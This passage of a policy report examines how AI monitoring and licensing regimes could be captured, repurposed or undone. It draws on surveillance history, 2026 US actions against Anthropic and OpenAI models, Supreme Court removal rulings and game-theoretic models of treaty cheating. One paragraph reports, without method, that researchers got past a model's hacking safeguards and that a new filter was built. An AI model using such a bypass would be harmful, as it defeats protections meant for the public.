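Capture is less likely if several powerful groups want different things from the regulator. AI companies disagree with one another about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, which put it on the opposite side from Leading the Future. State governments and campaigners have also won fights against the industry. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which much of the industry wanted, but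 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, however, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at many of the same state laws.

Competition between AI companies would probably do more to prevent cheating than to prevent weak rules. A company that learned of a rival's secret training run would have a strong reason to report it. If regulators proposed a looser limit for everyone, the same companies might all support it. Campaigners would still object, but part of their money comes from one of the companies, which could withdraw its support.

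A foreign government is a more independent check. Chinese inspectors would have no reason to protect an American company, so under MIRI's draft treaty a company that had captured only its own government couldn't get the threshold raised. But either government can also block a tighter threshold, so the company would only have to persuade one of them to refuse and wait for technical progress to make the existing threshold less effective.

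## How monitoring and licensing powers are turned to other ends

Like companies, the government that set up a regulator may have reasons to divert it from its original purpose, and it can often do so without changing the law. This report calls that repurposing, and privacy scholars call it function creep.

In 2021 the Dutch law professor Bert-Jaap Koops defined function creep as a change large enough to alter what a system is for, but gradual enough that people barely notice it. This excludes most of the new uses that organisations constantly find for their systems, which are usually harmless. Function creep may be defensible too, but it happens without anyone having to justify the new use.

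Repurposing can happen in three ways. Officials elsewhere in government may want data an agency collected for its own work. Lawyers may interpret a legal power more broadly than the legislators who granted it expected. Or an official who can refuse a company a licence may use that threat to get something else from it. Most of the evidence on the first two comes from surveillance agencies, whose records go back much further than any AI regulator's.

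### Telegrams, letters and tax files

In August 1945, American military intelligence asked three telegraph companies to keep supplying copies of international telegrams, as they had under wartime censorship. It wanted to read the coded messages of foreign governments. The companies agreed to do this without warrants, and the National Security Agency (NSA) later took over the arrangement. In the 1960s some of the telegrams began to arrive on magnetic tape, which a computer could search by name. The NSA started looking for Americans on its watch lists, including civil rights and antiwar activists. By the early 1970s its analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

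In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated this and other programmes and found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The FBI had begun a covert campaign against the Communist Party in 1956 and extended it to other political groups and to Martin Luther King. The campaign became public only because activists broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent the files to newspapers.

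The committee's findings on the Internal Revenue Service may be the most relevant to AI, because tax collection is ordinary civilian work. Between 1969 and 1973 the service opened intelligence files on more than 11,000 people and groups and started tax investigations for political reasons. It needed no new powers because it already had the right to look at anyone's finances.

### A wide reading of "relevant"

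Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 a secret court accepted the government's argument that this covered the records of nearly all domestic telephone calls. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because terrorists' calls would be somewhere in it.

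The court allowed the NSA to check incoming records only against numbers it had a specific reason to suspect. In January 2009 the agency admitted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on its alert list met that standard. The court tightened its supervision, but the public knew nothing about the programme until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said Congress had never meant to allow the programme.

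In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, and Congress banned bulk collection a month later. A narrower replacement ran into technical problems, and the NSA shut it down in 2019. Section 215 expired in March 2020. President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members in 2025.

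### Searches that auditors caught

Section 702, a 2008 surveillance power that Congress has to renew every few years, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This includes their correspondence with Americans, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's name if it expects to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

A court opinion made public in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. FBI staff had looked up 133 people arrested in connection with protests after the murder of George Floyd. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, only eight of whom had strong enough ties to foreign influence operations to justify a search. Justice Department auditors found these searches and reported them to the court.

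The FBI then required its staff to opt in to searching this data and to record their reasons. Its reported searches for Americans fell from about 119,000 in the year ending November 2022 to about 5,500 two years later. Audits can therefore reduce misuse once they find it, although these figures count all searches, not only improper ones.

### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app, and later a wearable token, recorded which other users a person had been near, so that health officials could trace COVID-19 infections. Ministers promised that officials would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly 80 percent of residents had joined, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code. The police had already used that power in a murder investigation.

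Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, said he had not thought of the code when he made the promise. If so, nobody planned the wider use, and the police kept a general power that the app's designers had overlooked. Within a month parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime. Police and prosecutors could request an AI inspectorate's records in the same way unless the law that created it overrode their general powers.

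| Programme | Started | Public learned | How it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA copying of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | Press reports and a Senate investigation | 30 years |
| FBI campaigns against political groups | 1956 | 1971 | Burglars took files from an FBI office | 15 years |
| Bulk telephone records under Section 215 | 2006 | 2013 | A contractor leaked a court order | 7 years |
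| Improper searches of Section 702 data | 2020 | 2023 | Auditors told a court, which later released its opinion | About 3 years |
| Police access to TraceTogether | 2020 | 2021 | A question in parliament | Under a year |

The two shortest delays occurred where someone independent had a right to ask questions. But the table can include only misuse that was eventually exposed. If hidden programmes each had a 10 percent chance of exposure per year, about one in eight would still be secret after 20 years.

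### The June order on advanced AI

AI model licensing has a much shorter history. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model the company said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A White House economic adviser suggested licensing such models the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. A draft executive order would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. Technology executives objected, and the order President Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

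The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom developers and officials select together. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

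CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted at the time that the order would change much, because most of the big developers already let the Commerce Department test their models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* warned that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or say when anyone else gets access, so officials and a developer could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. The article predicted that the leading companies would like this, because they would help decide who was included.

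### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

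Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

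The letter relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, and others questioned whether it applied. People use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and export rules had not covered remote access. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that export controls work by tracking physical goods, for instance by serial number, which is impossible with software used remotely.

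The department also avoided the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments normally give export licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that a letter of this kind needs no such review, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

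The restrictions ended on June 30, and both models came back the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research, and its reports on misuse before publication. Some of these promises continued earlier work, so it's hard to say how much the company conceded because of the letter. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government that could turn off its products.

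Kessler was more direct about leverage. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure (reported by S&P Global). The programme is voluntary only in a very limited sense, because companies that leave it risk losing their product.

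### Were the risks real?

The government had a reasonable case for acting. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Fable runs on the same underlying model, so anyone who got past its safeguards might gain some of that ability. The Commerce Secretary's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models.

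The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who got around one of Fable's safeguards. A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company denied this and said the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

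The two sides also disagree about what the bypass did. According to FOX Business, it opened up the full hacking ability of the more advanced model. Anthropic says it tested the technique and found that several weaker models, including competitors' models, could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The company still built a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

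An official who learns that hostile governments might be able to use a powerful hacking tool can't wait weeks for a full analysis. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a strongly critical account from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

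The letter is therefore a better example of a stretched legal power than of an illegitimate purpose. It also doesn't fit Koops's definition well, because it was widely noticed.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

A clearer case of leverage came earlier in the year. Anthropic's contract with the Defense Department barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted those limits removed, arguing that a contractor shouldn't decide which lawful military uses to permit. Anthropic refused, and in February the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to protect military systems from suppliers that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage.

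The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that a federal judge concluded the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. In the judge's view, officials had used a power meant for national security to punish a company for its terms of business. The administration continued to defend the designation in court.

Critics wondered whether the same quarrel had prompted the June letter. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that often litigates against the government, reports that allies of the administration deny it. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and two weeks later the government restricted a competitor that had no such quarrel, although it did so by request, whereas it had given Anthropic an order. Either a grudge or a sincere security concern could have led officials to send the same letter, and without published criteria an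 outsider can't tell which one did.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to hold back a model before release. The next day, OpenAI launched the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI said it had given the government the partners' names, and objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8.

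*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described the result as involuntary licensing with requirements that nobody knew, probably not even the administration. This uncertainty gives officials more leverage, because a company that can't tell how to comply has a strong reason to do what they want.

The framework was supposed to supply those rules. The White House met its August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). More than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked for its release, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued.

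On October 30 the government said it would release none of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list of withheld records. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another 28, nearly all emails to AI laboratories, name partners cleared to use a covered model before release and are dated from June 25 to September 17. OpenAI had called its own limited launch a short-term step, but officials were still clearing individual customers twelve weeks later.

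Some of this secrecy is justified. If attackers knew exactly what the tests measured, they could look for whatever the tests missed. But that doesn't explain why developers and the public can't know which models the rules cover. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing the threshold of computation or ability that triggers a review.

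Critics on the left and the right fear what officials could do under secret rules. The Center for American Progress thinks officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, hold back a competitor of a company in which the president had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) worries that the power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens protected speech. There is no public sign that any of these hypothetical abuses has happened, but most of the surveillance programmes in the table also showed no public sign of misuse for years.

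### Would AI inspectors learn as much about people?

Supporters of AI monitoring could fairly object that the surveillance cases are a poor comparison. The NSA collected telegrams and telephone records, which are about people, whereas an inspector at a data centre collects power readings and a register of computing jobs, which contain very few names. Knowing that 10,000 chips were used for a week to train a weather model would not help anyone find antiwar activists.

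This is right about chips, and it's a good reason to rely on them as far as possible. But the information an inspectorate holds would still interest other people in government. Under the MIRI draft, a developer hands over its code and data before a supervised training run, and a trade official or a politically connected competitor might like to see them. Early access to finished models is even more tempting. The NSA decides which models count as covered, but it also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds software flaws would help it do that. The June order calls for limits on how agencies use the models they receive, but any detailed limits are in the secret framework.

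Restrictions on research would require officials to collect much more information about individuals. To enforce the MIRI draft's limits, they would need to know who works on general AI methods, who employs them and what unpublished work they are doing. There might be few of these researchers, but they would include many of the people best able to criticise the regime, and the Church Committee found officials misusing lists of an agency's critics.

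Monitoring how people use models would collect the most information. Anthropic told customers that it would keep their Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and it has since promised to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse, though that doesn't mean handing over conversations. But if 100 million people each made one request a day and the monitoring software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent, reviewers would have 100,000 innocent conversations to look through every day, some of them about illness, money or politics. The June letter would have required collecting even more information, because barring foreigners without barring everybody requires checking who each user is.

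The regime would also come to resemble communications surveillance more closely as it ages. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually, as Matthew Barnett argued, individuals. This could happen sooner if somebody had already trained a dangerous model, because a few chips can run a copy. A legislature that approved the monitoring of a few large companies could therefore end up monitoring a large part of the public without ever voting to do so.

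### Who inherits a voluntary channel?

Mehta proposes that AI laboratories report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, but warns that the system could be turned against them. Officials might spy on laboratories' capabilities through the safety reports, force them to cooperate with intelligence agencies, demand hidden access to their models, or punish those that had fallen out of favour. Mehta wants to start with a voluntary pilot and make it law later, but concedes that a hostile government could inherit the pilot and make reporting compulsory without changing the pilot's structure.

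The United States did something similar with its 1940 census, which Americans answered under a law that kept their answers confidential. In March 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress suspended that protection for the war, even though people had already given their answers. The Census Bureau used the data to show the army how many people of Japanese descent lived in each neighbourhood on the West Coast, which helped the army remove them to camps. In 2007 the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that the bureau had also given the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943. That disclosure took 64 years to come out, longer than any case in the table.

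How much danger a voluntary channel adds depends on what else a government can do. In June the Commerce Department didn't need one, because it used a 2018 export law that would have left a country with no reporting system just as exposed. The channel provides information and a habit of cooperation. The framework has already gathered some of both, since the government told Protect Democracy that it drew up the partner lists from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. A later administration would know which organisations wanted the most powerful models and which its predecessor had trusted.

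Repurposing can also destroy a regime that depends on foreign cooperation. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission searched Iraq for chemical, biological and missile programmes. It accepted American help with intercepting the communications of the Iraqi units hiding the weapons, which also guarded Saddam Hussein. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the operation to gather intelligence of its own. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and could now say it had been right. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the commission never went back. Its successor didn't enter Iraq until November 2002.

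Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's most advanced data centres and read the code. Both governments would have strong reasons to use their inspectors to gather intelligence as well as to check compliance, and each would expect the other to do so.

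## How later governments and rival states undo the regime

A government that dislikes the regime can repeal the law or leave the treaty that created it, usually without breaking any rule.

### Why founders can't bind their successors

A legislature can normally repeal whatever an earlier one passed. If Congress declared an AI agency permanent, a later Congress and president could still change the law. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

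Founders can still slow a reversal, most often by giving decisions to officials whom politicians can't easily dismiss. This arrangement addresses a problem that the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described in 1977. A government that promises low inflation will later want a short boom, and because everyone foresees this, nobody believes the promise. Many countries have since made their central banks independent. A long AI moratorium has the same weakness, because every government might want it to last but also want an exception for one promising training run before the next election.

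Officials protected from dismissal can also be wrong, and voters then have few ways to correct them. An agency that kept refusing licences for harmless medical models could ignore a government elected to change its policy. If politicians can dismiss the agency's head, they can fix that mistake, but the next government inherits the same power, which leaves the agency open to coalitional drift.

### Reversals in Washington

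In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it.

The repeal was an open democratic choice. The 2024 Republican platform had promised it, and the new administration defended its policy in public. Abiri quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That policy didn't last either, because in June 2026 the same president signed the order under which the NSA decides which models count as covered. The United States had no general federal reporting duty for the sixteen months in between,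 which is more than enough time to train a leading model.

Officials can also disable a watchdog without changing the law that created it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had criticised the bulk collection of telephone records. In January 2025 the White House gave two of the board's Democratic members two days to resign and dismissed them when they didn't, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The White House also removed the third Democrat, which left the board with one member when it needs three for a quorum.

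The two sued, and in May a judge ruled their removal illegal. The judge wrote that unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) suspended the judge's order in July and later put the case on hold to wait for the Supreme Court. In November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the judges to protect the board's independence, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. By then the challenge to the dismissals, which were carried out in days, had lasted almost two years.

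Congress never voted to weaken the board, and the statute is unchanged, so this is a case of drift even though the dismissals were public.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The case the appeals court was waiting for concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had dismissed without the cause the law required. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of such commissions from such dismissals.

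The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be free to remove them. An agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A commission that licensed training runs would at least issue binding rules. In a separate case that day, the court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would lack.

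The president can now probably remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. By July 10 Trump had removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, as Blacksberg (2026) reported in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* Congress created many of these bodies assuming they would have some independence from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, and the three dissenters all suggested that Congress might never have given the agencies so much power without that assumption. Gorsuch added that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take the power back. The founders of an AI agency would at least know in advance that any power they create for a president they trust will pass to the next one.

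The ruling is hard to classify as either drift or democratic choice. It changed the effect of statutes that no legislature had amended, which looks like drift. Its defenders would answer that voters elect the president and have now regained control of officials they never chose. The ruling makes an AI monitoring regime easier to reverse, but it also makes one elected person clearly responsible for the reversal.

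Congress can still require a quorum before an agency acts, one of several options that the Congressional Research Service lists. A president could then stop the agency's work by dismissing enough members. That would weaken a regime in which developers may train a large model unless the agency objects, because it couldn't object. If developers need a licence first, the lack of a quorum would instead block new licences.

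### Europe's postponement

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in lifts. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties by sixteen months for stand-alone systems, to December 2027, and by a year for systems built into products, to August 2028. Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

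National governments helped to postpone the AI Act in an open vote, partly because many of them hadn't prepared for it. Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Marcelin (2026) found in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that by March 2026 the official list of national contact points had eight entries out of 27. In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law, counted nine states that had named both of the required authorities and six that had named neither. The technical standards were also late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives both delays as reasons for the amendment.

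epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, blames industry, which it accuses of holding up the standards and then asking the EU to "stop the clock". That would amount to capture if somebody could show the delay was deliberate. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, has a minister presenting the law as a step toward a more competitive Europe, so some of the support came from people who simply wanted lighter regulation.

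The amendment did, however, strengthen the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and may now inspect the AI systems in its charge on site. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are the part of it closest to monitoring frontier AI, so Europe loosened its rules for ordinary products while adding to the powers that an AI monitoring regime would need.

### When does cheating pay?

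An international regime can also collapse because a member state cheats. Suppose two states have agreed to restrain AI development. In each period, a state gets a payoff of R if both keep the agreement, T if it cheats without the other noticing, and P once the agreement has collapsed. The other state discovers cheating after k periods and then abandons the agreement for good. Each period counts for a fraction d of the one before, so a state with a low d cares little about the future.

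Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). Restraint pays at least as well as cheating if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. If d is 0.9, then d⁶ is 0.53 and d⁷ is 0.48, so restraint holds if inspectors find cheating within six periods. If T, the payoff from cheating, rises to 21, the right-hand side becomes 0.9 and inspectors must find cheating within one period. If T is above 21, restraint fails even when they find it that quickly.

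| Case | T | P | d | Longest delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| Large prize | 21 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Large prize, with a 10% chance of disaster for the cheater | 8.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Large prize, but both states dread the race that would follow | 21 | −19 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Modest prize, short-sighted government | 5 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Modest prize, 5% chance per period that the regime ends anyway | 5 | 1 | 0.855 | 4 |

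The last row combines the two problems of later governments and rival states. A state that expects its rival's next government to leave the regime has less to lose by cheating now, so domestic instability in one country weakens restraint in the other.

### Are AI bans like tax rules?

Matthew Barnett compared an indefinite pause to the fight against tax havens. Governments would raise more revenue if they all taxed capital at a decent rate, but a country that undercuts the others attracts their money. Tax havens have survived repeated attempts to abolish them. He expected advanced AI to enrich a country that broke the pause far more than low taxes could. That would make T very large in the formula, and the table's second row supports his worry.

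But tax havens have lasted mainly because other governments failed to punish them. Their tax rates are public, and for decades other governments did business with them anyway. When governments threatened penalties, part of the problem shrank. A 2010 American law imposed a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and over 100 jurisdictions now exchange account information automatically. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by about two-thirds in ten years. The 15 percent minimum tax on multinationals, agreed in 2021, has done worse. The United States disowned it in January 2025, and that June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from much of it.

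A haven also needs little more than a law and some banks, whereas a state that wants frontier AI needs chips that only a few firms can make. This advantage for regulators will shrink as training gets cheaper.

MIRI replies that leaders who understood the danger would have much less to gain from cheating. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban is realistic if world leaders come to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. In the formula, the effect of this belief depends on how likely a leader thinks disaster is. Suppose a leader values success at 21 and disaster at −100. A 1 percent chance of disaster lowers the expected prize only to 19.8, and inspectors would still have to find cheating within one period to deter it. At 10 percent they have two periods, at 13 percent about six, and at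 15 percent cheating is no longer attractive. Fear of disaster would therefore deter leaders who are very worried, but do little to restrain those who are only somewhat worried.

Fear of the race itself helps more. In the table's fourth row, the leader expects to cheat safely but fears what will happen when both states resume building. But a leader with the same fear who suspects that the rival has already cheated may decide that it's safer to build the system first.

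MIRI accepts on its page that some governments won't share its view, and also asks for monitoring and strict enforcement. It cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for checking compliance. The biological treaty is a poor precedent because it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped write that treaty and then broke it by running a very large secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

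The formula also overstates how durable an AI regime would be, because it assumes that a cheater stops gaining once discovered. With enough smuggled chips, a state could finish a leading training run in little more than a week. If that run produced a decisive system, the state would keep its advantage however severe the punishment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that good verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which lowers T as well as k. The paper also warns that such an agreement becomes dangerous if key states think a rival could suddenly break away.

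Rivals might instead restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher call the stability of that arrangement ambiguous, because it works only while each side can see and damage the other's projects. Projects are easier to see and damage when training takes many thousands of chips in one place.

### How arms agreements ended or held

Governments have often left arms agreements openly, and the formula explains little about those departures. An open departure gives the other side immediate notice, so k is zero, and no state that prefers R to P would leave. A state leaves openly when it has come to prefer having no agreement, which can happen as soon as a new government takes office.

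The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ended this way for the United States. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama made the deal without a Senate vote, and 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018 because he considered the deal too short and too narrow, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, against a limit of 3.67 percent. American officials had estimated that under the deal Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. By early 2023 they estimated that it would need about twelve days.

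North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but the government claimed that one day was enough because it had suspended its 1993 notice a day before that notice was due to take effect. It kept its reactor and its plutonium. Two decades of sanctions have not made it give up the weapons it went on to build, and its artillery near Seoul made a military response very risky. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by requiring a departing state to disable its large chip clusters before it leaves, but someone would still have to enforce that requirement against a state determined to keep them.

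Peter Barnett points to the START treaties as evidence that hostile powers will accept intrusive inspection, and the United States and Russia did accept it for decades. New START, in force from 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty and its limits expired without a replacement on February 5, 2026, almost six years after inspections stopped.

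The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere has lasted much better. An informal moratorium failed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing after almost three years. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that confined tests to underground sites. France and China refused to join, but both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. China carried out the last such test in October 1980. The 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never entered into force, but from mid-1998 to the end of 2025 only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion.

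Two features of the 1963 treaty explain much of this. Fallout and shock waves revealed violations without inspectors, so k was tiny. The signatories could keep developing weapons through underground tests, so they gave up little and T was low. An AI regime could copy the second feature by leaving existing models and medical AI alone, as the MIRI draft does. The first would be harder to copy, because a hidden training run produces no fallout or shock waves.

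The yearly risk of collapse also rises with each additional government whose departure would end the agreement. Peter Barnett warns that AI development may spread to more countries, and more of them may align with neither Washington nor Beijing. He also thinks that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to punish others. That seems plausible while the same leaders hold office.

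### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second before the American administration changed. They resumed talks in September 2026, when the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

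Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

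None of this restricts a training run or lets an inspector into a data centre, so neither side has anything to cheat on yet. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty didn't exist, and these statements fall far short of it. A channel for incidents could still be useful, because each government could use it to ask about a suspicious event before assuming the worst. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban.

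An agreement would also have to outlast the people who made it. If Trump signed one without the Senate's consent, the president who takes office in January 2029 could withdraw from it as easily as Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal.

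## When the regime outlasts its purpose

Governments that protected an AI regime well enough from their successors and rivals might later be unable to end it. A ban that stayed in force after AI had become safe enough would deny people any benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each unnecessary year of the ban would result in about six million preventable deaths.

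Judging by other institutions, a permanent ban would be unusual. National constitutions have about a 3.6 percent chance of ending each year. At that rate, the regime would have a 3 percent chance of still being in force a century after its purpose had ended, but a 34 percent chance after 30 years, so a ban that ends decades late is a realistic worry. In 2023 Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of a similar outcome, in which legal restrictions with no fixed end date hold back the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

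### How long would be long enough?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In the simplest version of his model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 years by curing ageing. Launching it immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97 percent.

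Waiting can still be better, because safety research lowers the risk, but people die while they wait. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Waiting then pays only while the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

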